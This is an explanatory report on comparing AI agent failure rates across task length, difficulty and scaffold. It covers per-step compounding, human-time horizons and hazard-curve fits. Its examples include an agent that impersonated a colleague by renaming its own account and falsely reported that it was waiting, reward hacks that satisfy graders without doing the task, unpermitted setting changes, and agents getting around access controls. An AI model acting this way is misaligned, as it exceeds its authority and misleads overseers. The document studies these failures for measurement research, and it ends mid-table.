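# Comparing AI Agent Failure Rates Across Task Length, Difficulty and Scaffold

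## What a failure rate measures and what changes when agents improve

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and call other programs. Someone gives the agent a task, and it works until it declares the task finished, gives up or runs out of time. Researchers and companies count how often agents fail, and they want to compare one generation with the next. Raw counts do not allow that comparison because people give newer agents longer and harder tasks, often in newer software, so a change in the failure rate has several possible causes.

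### Agents, runs and steps

Developers call the software around the model a scaffold, or a harness. It supplies the tools and prompts, stores memory, retries after errors and decides when to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. A system is a particular model in a particular scaffold, and almost every published failure rate is for a system rather than a model alone.

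A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and their results during that run. A step is one action together with the environment's response. For example, the agent issues a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. The scaffold determines where one step ends and the next begins. If a model sends five commands at once, one scaffold may log a single step and another may log five.

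METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit tests AI systems. Staff pair a model with a scaffold, adjust the pairing on a small set of development tasks, then run it six independent times on each task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Each run may take many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore runs where necessary.

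### Failing a task and showing a failure mode

An agent can fail to do what the task required. It can also do something it had no permission to do, even in a run that completes the task. Wang and colleagues formally distinguish task completion from policy-compliant completion. The first requires only that the intended outcome holds at the end of the run. The second also requires that the task authorized every action and that nothing the task was meant to preserve has broken.

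A failure mode is one specified kind of failure, such as gaming a test or exceeding instructions. Wang and colleagues discuss a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run failed, and the agent also exceeded its authority. If the colleague had replied with the location, the agent might have finished the job, and a grader that inspected only the repository and the server would then have recorded a success.

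Some evaluations therefore grade each run twice. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the task's own evaluator checks the end state, and a second program checks the databases, the call log and the agent's messages for seven failure modes. The second program can flag a run that the evaluator passed.

Other papers count different kinds of failure, such as breaking the task's rules and running out of time, in one total. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a faulty service and declare when they had finished. They failed in 1,948 of 3,000 trials (65%). In 448 of these failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. In 317, the agent ran out of time or steps before it had both repaired the service and declared it done.

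An agent that stops and asks for help presents a similar problem. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure. Only 26 treated safe stopping, where the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, as a separate outcome. A newer agent that stops more often on impossible tasks could look worse on some of the other 76.

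### The count and the exposure

A failure rate is a fraction:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

The exposure measures how much chance there was to fail. The 448 unpermitted changes in *Incident-Arena* come to 15% of all trials and 23% of all failures. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on how often the agents failed for unrelated reasons, so a failure mode's share of failures can rise even as it becomes less common.

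Six exposures are in common use.

| Exposure | Example of a rate | What else moves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Runs with an unauthorized action ÷ all runs | Length of the tasks; number of retries |
| Steps | Failed commands ÷ all commands | How the scaffold divides steps; idle or repeated steps |
| Tokens | Failures per million tokens | How much text the model writes |
| Human task hours | Failures per hour a skilled person would need | Accuracy of the human times |
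| Opportunities | Gamed tests ÷ chances to game a test | What the evaluators count as a chance |
| All failures | Unauthorized actions ÷ failed runs | How often the agent fails in other ways |

A single study may use several denominators. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, divides badly formed commands by all commands, but successful recoveries by the episodes in which the agent attempted one. An agent that attempts recovery only in easy cases would score well on the recovery measure.

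A failure rate per run doesn't show how much happened inside each run. Bouke treats the number of attempts that a scaffold allows as an exposure. Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of taking an action with effects outside its limits, and that either one ends the run. Raising the number of allowed attempts from one to ten then raises the share of runs that end in such an action from 1% to about 9%, even though the agent is the same.

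Measuring failures per step has a different weakness, because failing can itself add steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In the run with the renamed account, the agent took 98 actions, 81 of which were waiting. If we count the renaming as one failure, the rate is 1 in 98 steps, but it would be 1 in 17 without the waiting, which made the agent look safer per step.

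Human task time, the time a skilled person needs to do the task, avoids this because it does not depend on what the agent did. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a human would need. Under that model, each added minute reduces the chance of success by the same factor, so the same agent will fail more often on longer tasks.

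### How far task length has moved

The time horizon measures an agent's ability as the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of the successful attempts, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

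A long task, in METR's sense, has parts that depend on one another, as when each repair to a complex system reveals the next fault. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

In its January 2026 table, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so later tables can differ. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned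 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in METR's new task suite are estimates, not measurements. Even so, agents can clearly now do tasks that defeated those of early 2025, and testers and users have moved on to longer ones.

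### Three changes at once

METR has been adding longer tasks to its suite. The January 2026 revision expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same old agent would probably have a higher average failure rate on the enlarged suite than it had before.

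Tasks can also get harder without getting longer. Difficulty is how likely agents of a given ability are to fail a task, whatever its length. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Length alone cannot explain that difference. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. The November suite also includes open-ended work for which no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Agents would fail more often on a suite with more such tasks, even if the average task length stayed the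 same.

Scaffolds also change. Most models in METR's earlier series ran in one METR scaffold. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model from several, including the coding products Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but it means that two points on the chart may differ in scaffold as well as model.

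Scaffolds can cause failures themselves. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Fixing that fault would lower the failure rate without changing the model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks. On tasks that would take a human two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The failure rates therefore fell from 77% to 54% and from 87% to 65%. Grouping tasks by human time removes much of the effect of length, but not the effect of difficulty or kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs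 and in 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. With the same agents, the overall success rate would be 52% if researchers split their requests evenly between those two jobs, and 68% if four in five requests were for monitoring.

OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would make the newer models look more improved than they are. Or they may have handed over harder jobs as their trust grew, in which case the agents improved by more than the figures show. Success rates by task length cannot separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks people gave them.

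### Propensity, reliability and the number of incidents

Which exposure to use as the denominator of a failure rate depends on what the comparison is for. Someone studying the model itself wants to know its propensity, meaning how likely it is to game a test or exceed its instructions when it has the chance. The natural denominator is then the number of opportunities, the points in a run where that failure mode could occur. Both models are run on the same tasks with the same scaffold.

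Bouke also separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits from the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In 20 of the 22 incidents he examined, the environment let it succeed. A rate of successful breaches therefore reflects loose permissions as well as the agent's tendencies. Bouke notes that the two chances are not fully separate, because what an agent attempts depends on which tools it can use and which earlier attempts were blocked.

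A company deciding whether to hand work over to an agent needs to know how reliable the whole system is on the tasks it will actually receive. The relevant failure rate is failures per run, or per human hour of work, in real use. Adjusting that rate to remove the effect of a better scaffold would be a mistake, because the company gets the scaffold too.

Test results can be a poor guide to reliability in this sense. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research work only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer. Naam is arguing against forecasts of fast progress, and his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while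 an employee who knows the project would need less time. But by Naam's account, METR's staff expected that difference to explain a factor of about ten at most.

Regulators, insurers and security teams may care less about either rate than about how many incidents to expect in a month. That number is the rate multiplied by the volume of use. Infobae reports that each OpenAI researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May. The rate per agent workday would have had to fall to one eleventh of its May level to keep incidents per researcher constant.

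Large numbers of agents also make rare events likely. If N independent agents each have a chance F of committing at least one breach, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With F at 0.1% and 1,000 agents, that is 63%. Bouke warns that a shared environment or a shared model can break the independence. The expected number of agents with a breach is one with or without independence, but correlated agents could produce none for a long time and then many together.

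Incident catalogs are relevant only to this last concern. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records, and an agent acted in 380 of them. Nobody discloses the runs in which nothing went wrong, so there is no total number of runs from which to calculate a failure rate. The registry may have grown from year to year even if agents became safer per run.

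## Error per step and error per task

The simplest way to compare agents that worked on tasks of different lengths is to convert each failure rate per task into an error rate per step, using a one-line probability formula. But the conversion relies on assumptions about agents that are often false, and its result depends on how a scaffold divides work into steps.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent has the same probability q of making an error at every step, and an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another. Suppose also that the agent never corrects an error and that any error ruins the task. The agent gets each step right with probability 1 − q, so it gets n steps right in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability F of failing the task is the remainder:

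F = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Solving for q gives the error per step that would produce an observed failure rate per task:

q = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

To find the length H at which success falls to some level s, set (1 − q)^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln s ÷ ln(1 − q)

| Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
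| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When the error rate per step, q, is small, the 50% length is about 0.69 ÷ q, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate per step can do tasks about ten times as long.

The inverse formula is more useful for comparing generations of agents. If an older agent fails 40% of 20-step tasks and a newer agent fails 60% of 100-step tasks, the formula gives error rates of 2.5% and 0.9% per step. The newer agent fails more of its tasks, but its error rate per step is about a third of the older agent's.

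*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for H and points out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the feasible length by ten, even though the gain looks small on a test of short questions. Each halving of the error per step, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, roughly doubles that length, so progress on short tests can appear to stall while agents take on much longer tasks.

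### Adding up a long list of numbers

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether a model's error rate per step stays constant. They wanted a task with steps so easy that only its length could cause errors. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

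The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Even so, the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the model's rate on the first turn.

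The error rate per turn rose as the run went on. The researchers scored each turn separately and counted it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so earlier mistakes did not count against later turns. The rise could have happened because the transcript was getting longer, or because the model's own mistakes were accumulating in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting value, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy to length over 100 turns, but they still did worse when the history contained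 more errors.

Models trained to reason before answering behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was wrong or every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in the transcript. The experiment also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers.

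Reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed reasoning models failed attempts at a problem and found that their new attempts were more often wrong and resembled the failed ones in structure. Labeling the failed attempts as incorrect did not remove the effect. It was smaller in frontier models than in small ones, but still present. These results may differ from those for the running sum because the models were retrying the same problem, whereas each turn of the running sum requires a new addition. An agent that has just run a failing command is usually retrying the same problem.

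The harm seems to come specifically from a model's own failures. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models repaired programs less well when their own failed program was in the prompt than when they started again. Including the failed program lowered their performance by 6.1 percentage points, while including a similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not lower it. The effect disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

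### A million moves without an error

The error per step can stay constant under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks needs at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. The researchers made a fresh call to a model for each move, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. As they added disks, the error per move stayed about the same.

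This result is compatible with the rising error in the running-sum task because the Hanoi calls contained no history of mistakes for the model to imitate. When estimating the error rate, the researchers also gave the model the correct position before each sampled move. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they showed a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns. Whether error per step stays constant therefore depends on both the model and what the scaffold keeps in the model's context.

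A constant error still compounds. At one error in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers, the chance of a flawless 20-disk run is effectively zero. So they had the model answer each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

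With p at 0.999, the whole run would succeed about 35% of the time with a lead of two votes and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The researchers used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it made every move correctly.

Some moves were more error-prone than the average. If every move had been equally error-prone, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the puzzle. The actual number was much higher until the researchers began discarding overlong and badly formatted answers. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Without voting, a move like that could make almost every run fail, however low the average error rate was.

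### Where the assumptions fail

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if errors are independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this on workflows of up to 20 dependent segments, in which agents call a series of software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when it attempted them one at a time. If errors were independent, it would succeed on 35% of 20-segment chains, but it succeeded on 72.7%.

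Part of that gap comes from the grading, because the chains were scored only on the final result and the earlier checks it depended on. The rest arises because a model that handles the early segments of a workflow usually handles the later ones too, which raises the success rate for a given average error. For example, an agent with a 5% error rate on every step completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it instead makes no errors on half of the tasks and has a 10% error rate per step on the other half, its average error rate is still 5%, but it completes 56%.

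Applying the inverse formula to the 72.7% gives an error of 1.6% per segment, but the measured error on single segments was 5.1%. If one team tested an agent on single segments and another tested the same agent on chains and applied the formula, the second team would report a per-segment error rate less than a third as high.

Errors also cluster within a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labeled each step of agents' runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, where the agent operates ordinary programs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks may explain some of this clustering, since they can produce many wrong steps without one causing the next. But the study's language-model judges traced most invalid commands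 and repeated actions to a fault several steps earlier.

When errors cluster, "error per step" can mean either the share of all steps that are wrong or the chance of going wrong from a clean start. If the software engineering figures hold throughout a long run, the first is 4.8% and the second is 3.0%. With the first rate, the formula predicts that 37% of 20-step runs will be flawless; with the second, it predicts 54%. Each lapse lasts an average of 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, so counting wrong steps overstates the number of separate mistakes.

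The position of the first mistake in a run could show whether the risk of error is constant. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs and found that the fault that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. This is only weak evidence that the first decisions are the riskiest, because failing prolongs a run, which makes the fault look earlier as a share of the total, and because a constant rate of nearly four errors per run would put the first one just as early.

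Agents sometimes recover from errors, contrary to the assumption that they never do, but weak agents recover from few. In *ReflectPO* (2026), between 79% and 96% of runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use contained an error, and the model later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so these figures do not show how much recovery itself helps.

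Training can change how often an agent recovers from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model before and after reinforcement learning on 191 partial runs that each contained a failed tool call. The original model fixed the call in its next action 27.2% of the time, and the trained model 41.4%. If both models made errors at 1% of steps, and only the errors they did not fix in the next action were fatal, the 50% length would be 95 steps for the original model and 118 for the trained one. Measuring only how often they made errors would not reveal this difference.

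Finally, errors at many steps cannot make the task fail. The 20.6% of runs that succeeded without any recovery must have contained errors that did not affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues note that in the run where an agent renamed its own account, only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related argument about the text that models write, citing research in which 5% to 10% of tokens largely determined the outcome. That argument is theoretical and concerns tokens, so we can't infer from it what share of an agent's steps are decisive. The share matters because an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 37% of 100-step tasks if every step is decisive and 90% if only ten are.

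A slightly better formula replaces q with the rate of fatal errors:

fatal error per step = q × c × (1 − r)

Here c is the share of errors that would ruin the task if uncorrected, and r is the share of those that the agent repairs. Working backwards from task failures gives only this product, so it cannot show whether a newer agent makes fewer mistakes, makes less serious ones or repairs more of them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

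### Why a step is a poor unit

Even if the formula held exactly, two agents' errors per step would be comparable only if their steps contained similar amounts of work. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counted the steps that three coding systems took on the Lite and Verified versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair.

| System | Version | Mean steps, solved | Mean steps, failed | Extra steps when failing |
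|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61 | 80 | 31% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54 | 99 | 82% |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158 | 178 | 13% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152 | 180 | 19% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87 | 136 | 57% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 147 | 221 | 51% |

SWE-agent generally took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands. The systems ran different models, so the scaffold may not account for all of the difference. The way of counting matters too. Majgaonkar and colleagues counted a thought, an action and its result as three steps, which other researchers would count as one. Suppose two systems both fail 30% of the same tasks, one in 60 steps and the other in 160. Their errors per step come out at 0.59% and 0.22%, though they are equally reliable. (A scaffold can also change how many tasks the agent completes, which is a separate matter.)

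The amount of work in a step also changes from one generation of models to the next. In another part of their study, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could handle no more than six, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, handled 2,176. Many scaffolds would log either turn as one step.

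There is also no fixed number of small steps that carries the same risk of error as one large step. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions the same and varied how many the model did per turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with medium-sized turns.

Failures also add steps, as the last column of the table shows. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file, and simulating faults (a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that would not load). To allow for differences between systems, they divided each run's step count by the same system's average on the same task without a fault. Runs with a fault were two to three times as long as normal. They were longest when the agent also did something unsafe, such as searching through unrelated files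 or getting around an access control.

These extra steps go into the denominator of any rate per step. If an agent makes the same number of errors in a run three times as long, its error per step falls by two thirds. If it also makes errors during the extra steps, the rate per step still understates the increase per run. Jha and colleagues report 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with a simulated fault. In ordinary successful runs, their classifier flagged 0.41 per 1,000, which they treat as false alarms. The rate per step was about 160 times as high in the runs with a fault. Because those runs were also two to three times as long, harmful steps per run would have been roughly 330 to 490 times as high. Both ratios are rough because the classifier flagged only three behaviors in 406 ordinary runs.

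One remedy is to divide by the number of steps the task requires instead of the number the agent took. For Towers of Hanoi with D disks, the required number is exactly 2^D − 1. For most real work nobody knows the required number, because there are many good ways to fix a program or answer a question. Jha and colleagues divided by a system's own average step count in fault-free runs, which is good for studying how a fault affects that system. But this average differs between systems, so dividing by it cannot put them on a common scale, as human task time can.

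### When fewer steps make an agent look worse

Newer agents often need fewer steps for the same task, so a failure mode can become less frequent per run but more frequent per step. Suppose an older agent takes 100 steps on a task and causes 0.10 incidents per run, while its successor takes 40 steps and causes 0.06 incidents per run. The rate per run falls by 40%, but the rate per step rises by 50%, from 0.0010 to 0.0015 incidents.

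| | Older agent | Newer agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per task | 0.10 | 0.06 | −40% |
| Steps per task | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Incidents per 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |

The newer agent is safer for anyone who wants the task done. Its incident rate per step rose because steps fell by more than incidents did (0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5). This would happen if, for instance, the developers had removed a lot of harmless rereading of files and a smaller share of the risky actions. Similarly, if the older agent had reread files for another 100 steps, its rate per step would have halved, but the number of incidents would have been the same.

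Any denominator that is fixed by the task shows the correct direction of change. If the task requires 30 steps, incidents per 1,000 required steps fall from 3.3 to 2.0, the same 40% drop as in incidents per task. The rate per step actually taken is useful to someone who reviews agents' logs. In 1,000 steps, a reviewer should expect to find 1.5 incidents from the newer agent and one from the older agent, but the newer agent's steps will cover 25 completed tasks instead of ten.

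## Failure as a function of human task time

Human task time measures a task's length independently of the agent and its scaffold. A task that takes a skilled person an hour counts as one hour whether an agent takes 40 steps or 400. Researchers can then measure how fast an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and test whether a single figure, such as failures per human hour, can describe that decline.

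### Measuring human time

A task's measured length depends on who performs it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained one of METR's code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same faults. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so a failure rate per human hour would be about 16 times as high if it were calculated from the maintainer's time. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

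Failure rates also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A failure rate per human hour therefore applies only to the kind of work measured and the group of people timed.

The human task times are also noisy. In a March analysis of its modeling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

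### Three curves through the same data

Let S be an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and let H be the agent's 50% time horizon. Researchers have fitted three main curves for S to METR's data. All three give S = 50% at t = H, but they differ for shorter and longer tasks.

Ord's half-life model, from *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If it never changes, success falls exponentially:

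S = 2^(−t/H)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks will complete 25% of two-hour tasks. The success rate is the same whether we treat an hour of work as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task. Errors would then compound with each minute of human task time, as they do with each agent step.

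Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. But other agents' 80% horizons were also shorter than the model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, rather than about three times.

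The Weibull curve adds a second number, k, which lets the hazard change with length:

S = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

This is Ord's model when k = 1. The hazard rises during the task when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1, in which case an agent that has gotten through the early part is less likely to fail in the next minute. Engineers use the same curve for machine parts, some of which fail early from defects and others late from wear.

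METR's own curve comes from the statistics of human testing, where a person's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

S = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^β)

The slope β controls how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. The curve is an S-shaped logistic function when plotted against the logarithm of t. An agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so its 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/β).

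The table compares the three curves, using a k of 0.6 and a β of 0.8.

| Curve | Success at t = H/10 | Success at t = 4H | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 6% | H ÷ 3.1 | H ÷ 69 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 20% | H ÷ 6.6 | H ÷ 1,160 |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 86% | 25% | H ÷ 5.7 | H ÷ 312 |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the constant-hazard curve predicts that 7% of one-hour tasks will fail, and the Weibull curve predicts 16%. On 40-hour tasks, the Weibull curve predicts about three times as many successes as the constant-hazard curve. An estimate based only on the 50% horizon could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three about the failure rate on much shorter tasks, which may be most of the tasks that users assign.

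### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to METR's results for each model and for the human testers, and estimated k to be below 1 for every model. Hamilton puts the strongest models between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes the models as clustering around 0.6. The difference matters because a k of 0.9 is close to a constant hazard, with 92% success at H/10 and 9% at 4H.

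Hamilton found no link between k and how strong a model was. Stronger models instead had a larger scale (set by H in the formula above), which stretches the whole curve toward longer tasks. If this is right, several years of progress moved the decline to longer tasks without changing its shape.

For people, k was about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while agents keep failing at a higher background rate. The human data are a weak basis for this comparison. Kwa and colleagues put the testers' own 50% horizon at about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them to work for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues also note that the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. If such failures were about as common on short tasks as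 on long ones, they would flatten the curve and lower k. The human curve also pools people of different ability, whereas each agent has its own curve.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one. A standard measure of fit favored the Weibull for seven models and the logistic for seven others, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favored the logistic. In its March analysis, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The Weibull curve again did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent, which agrees with Hamilton's finding that the shape doesn't depend on the model's strength.

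Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and now thinks that agents probably do not have a half-life. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would explain this, but the model's estimated k was similar to that of other agents, so Ord suspects noise.

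The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. This ratio depends on the parameters. The logistic horizon is about four times as long as the Weibull horizon with the values in the table, and about twelve times as long if β is 1 instead. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

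According to METR's January note, the present data cannot establish a 99% horizon. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and METR's whole suite has 228. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible to pass, every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Results at one end of the curve can distort estimates at the other. In its March analysis, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results, changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and refitted the logistic curve. The altered results describe a strictly better agent, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original fitted curve, which raised the 50% horizon.

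### Failures per human hour

If the hazard is constant, one figure for failures per human hour describes an agent on tasks of any length. Calculating it takes some care because a run can fail only once. Dividing the number of failures by the total human hours of the tasks attempted gives a figure that falls with length even under a constant hazard, since a four-hour task that fails in its first minute still adds four hours to the denominator. The correct figure is

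failures per human hour = −ln S ÷ t

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two calculations give the following results:

| Task length | Failures ÷ hours, constant hazard | −ln S ÷ t, constant hazard | −ln S ÷ t, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
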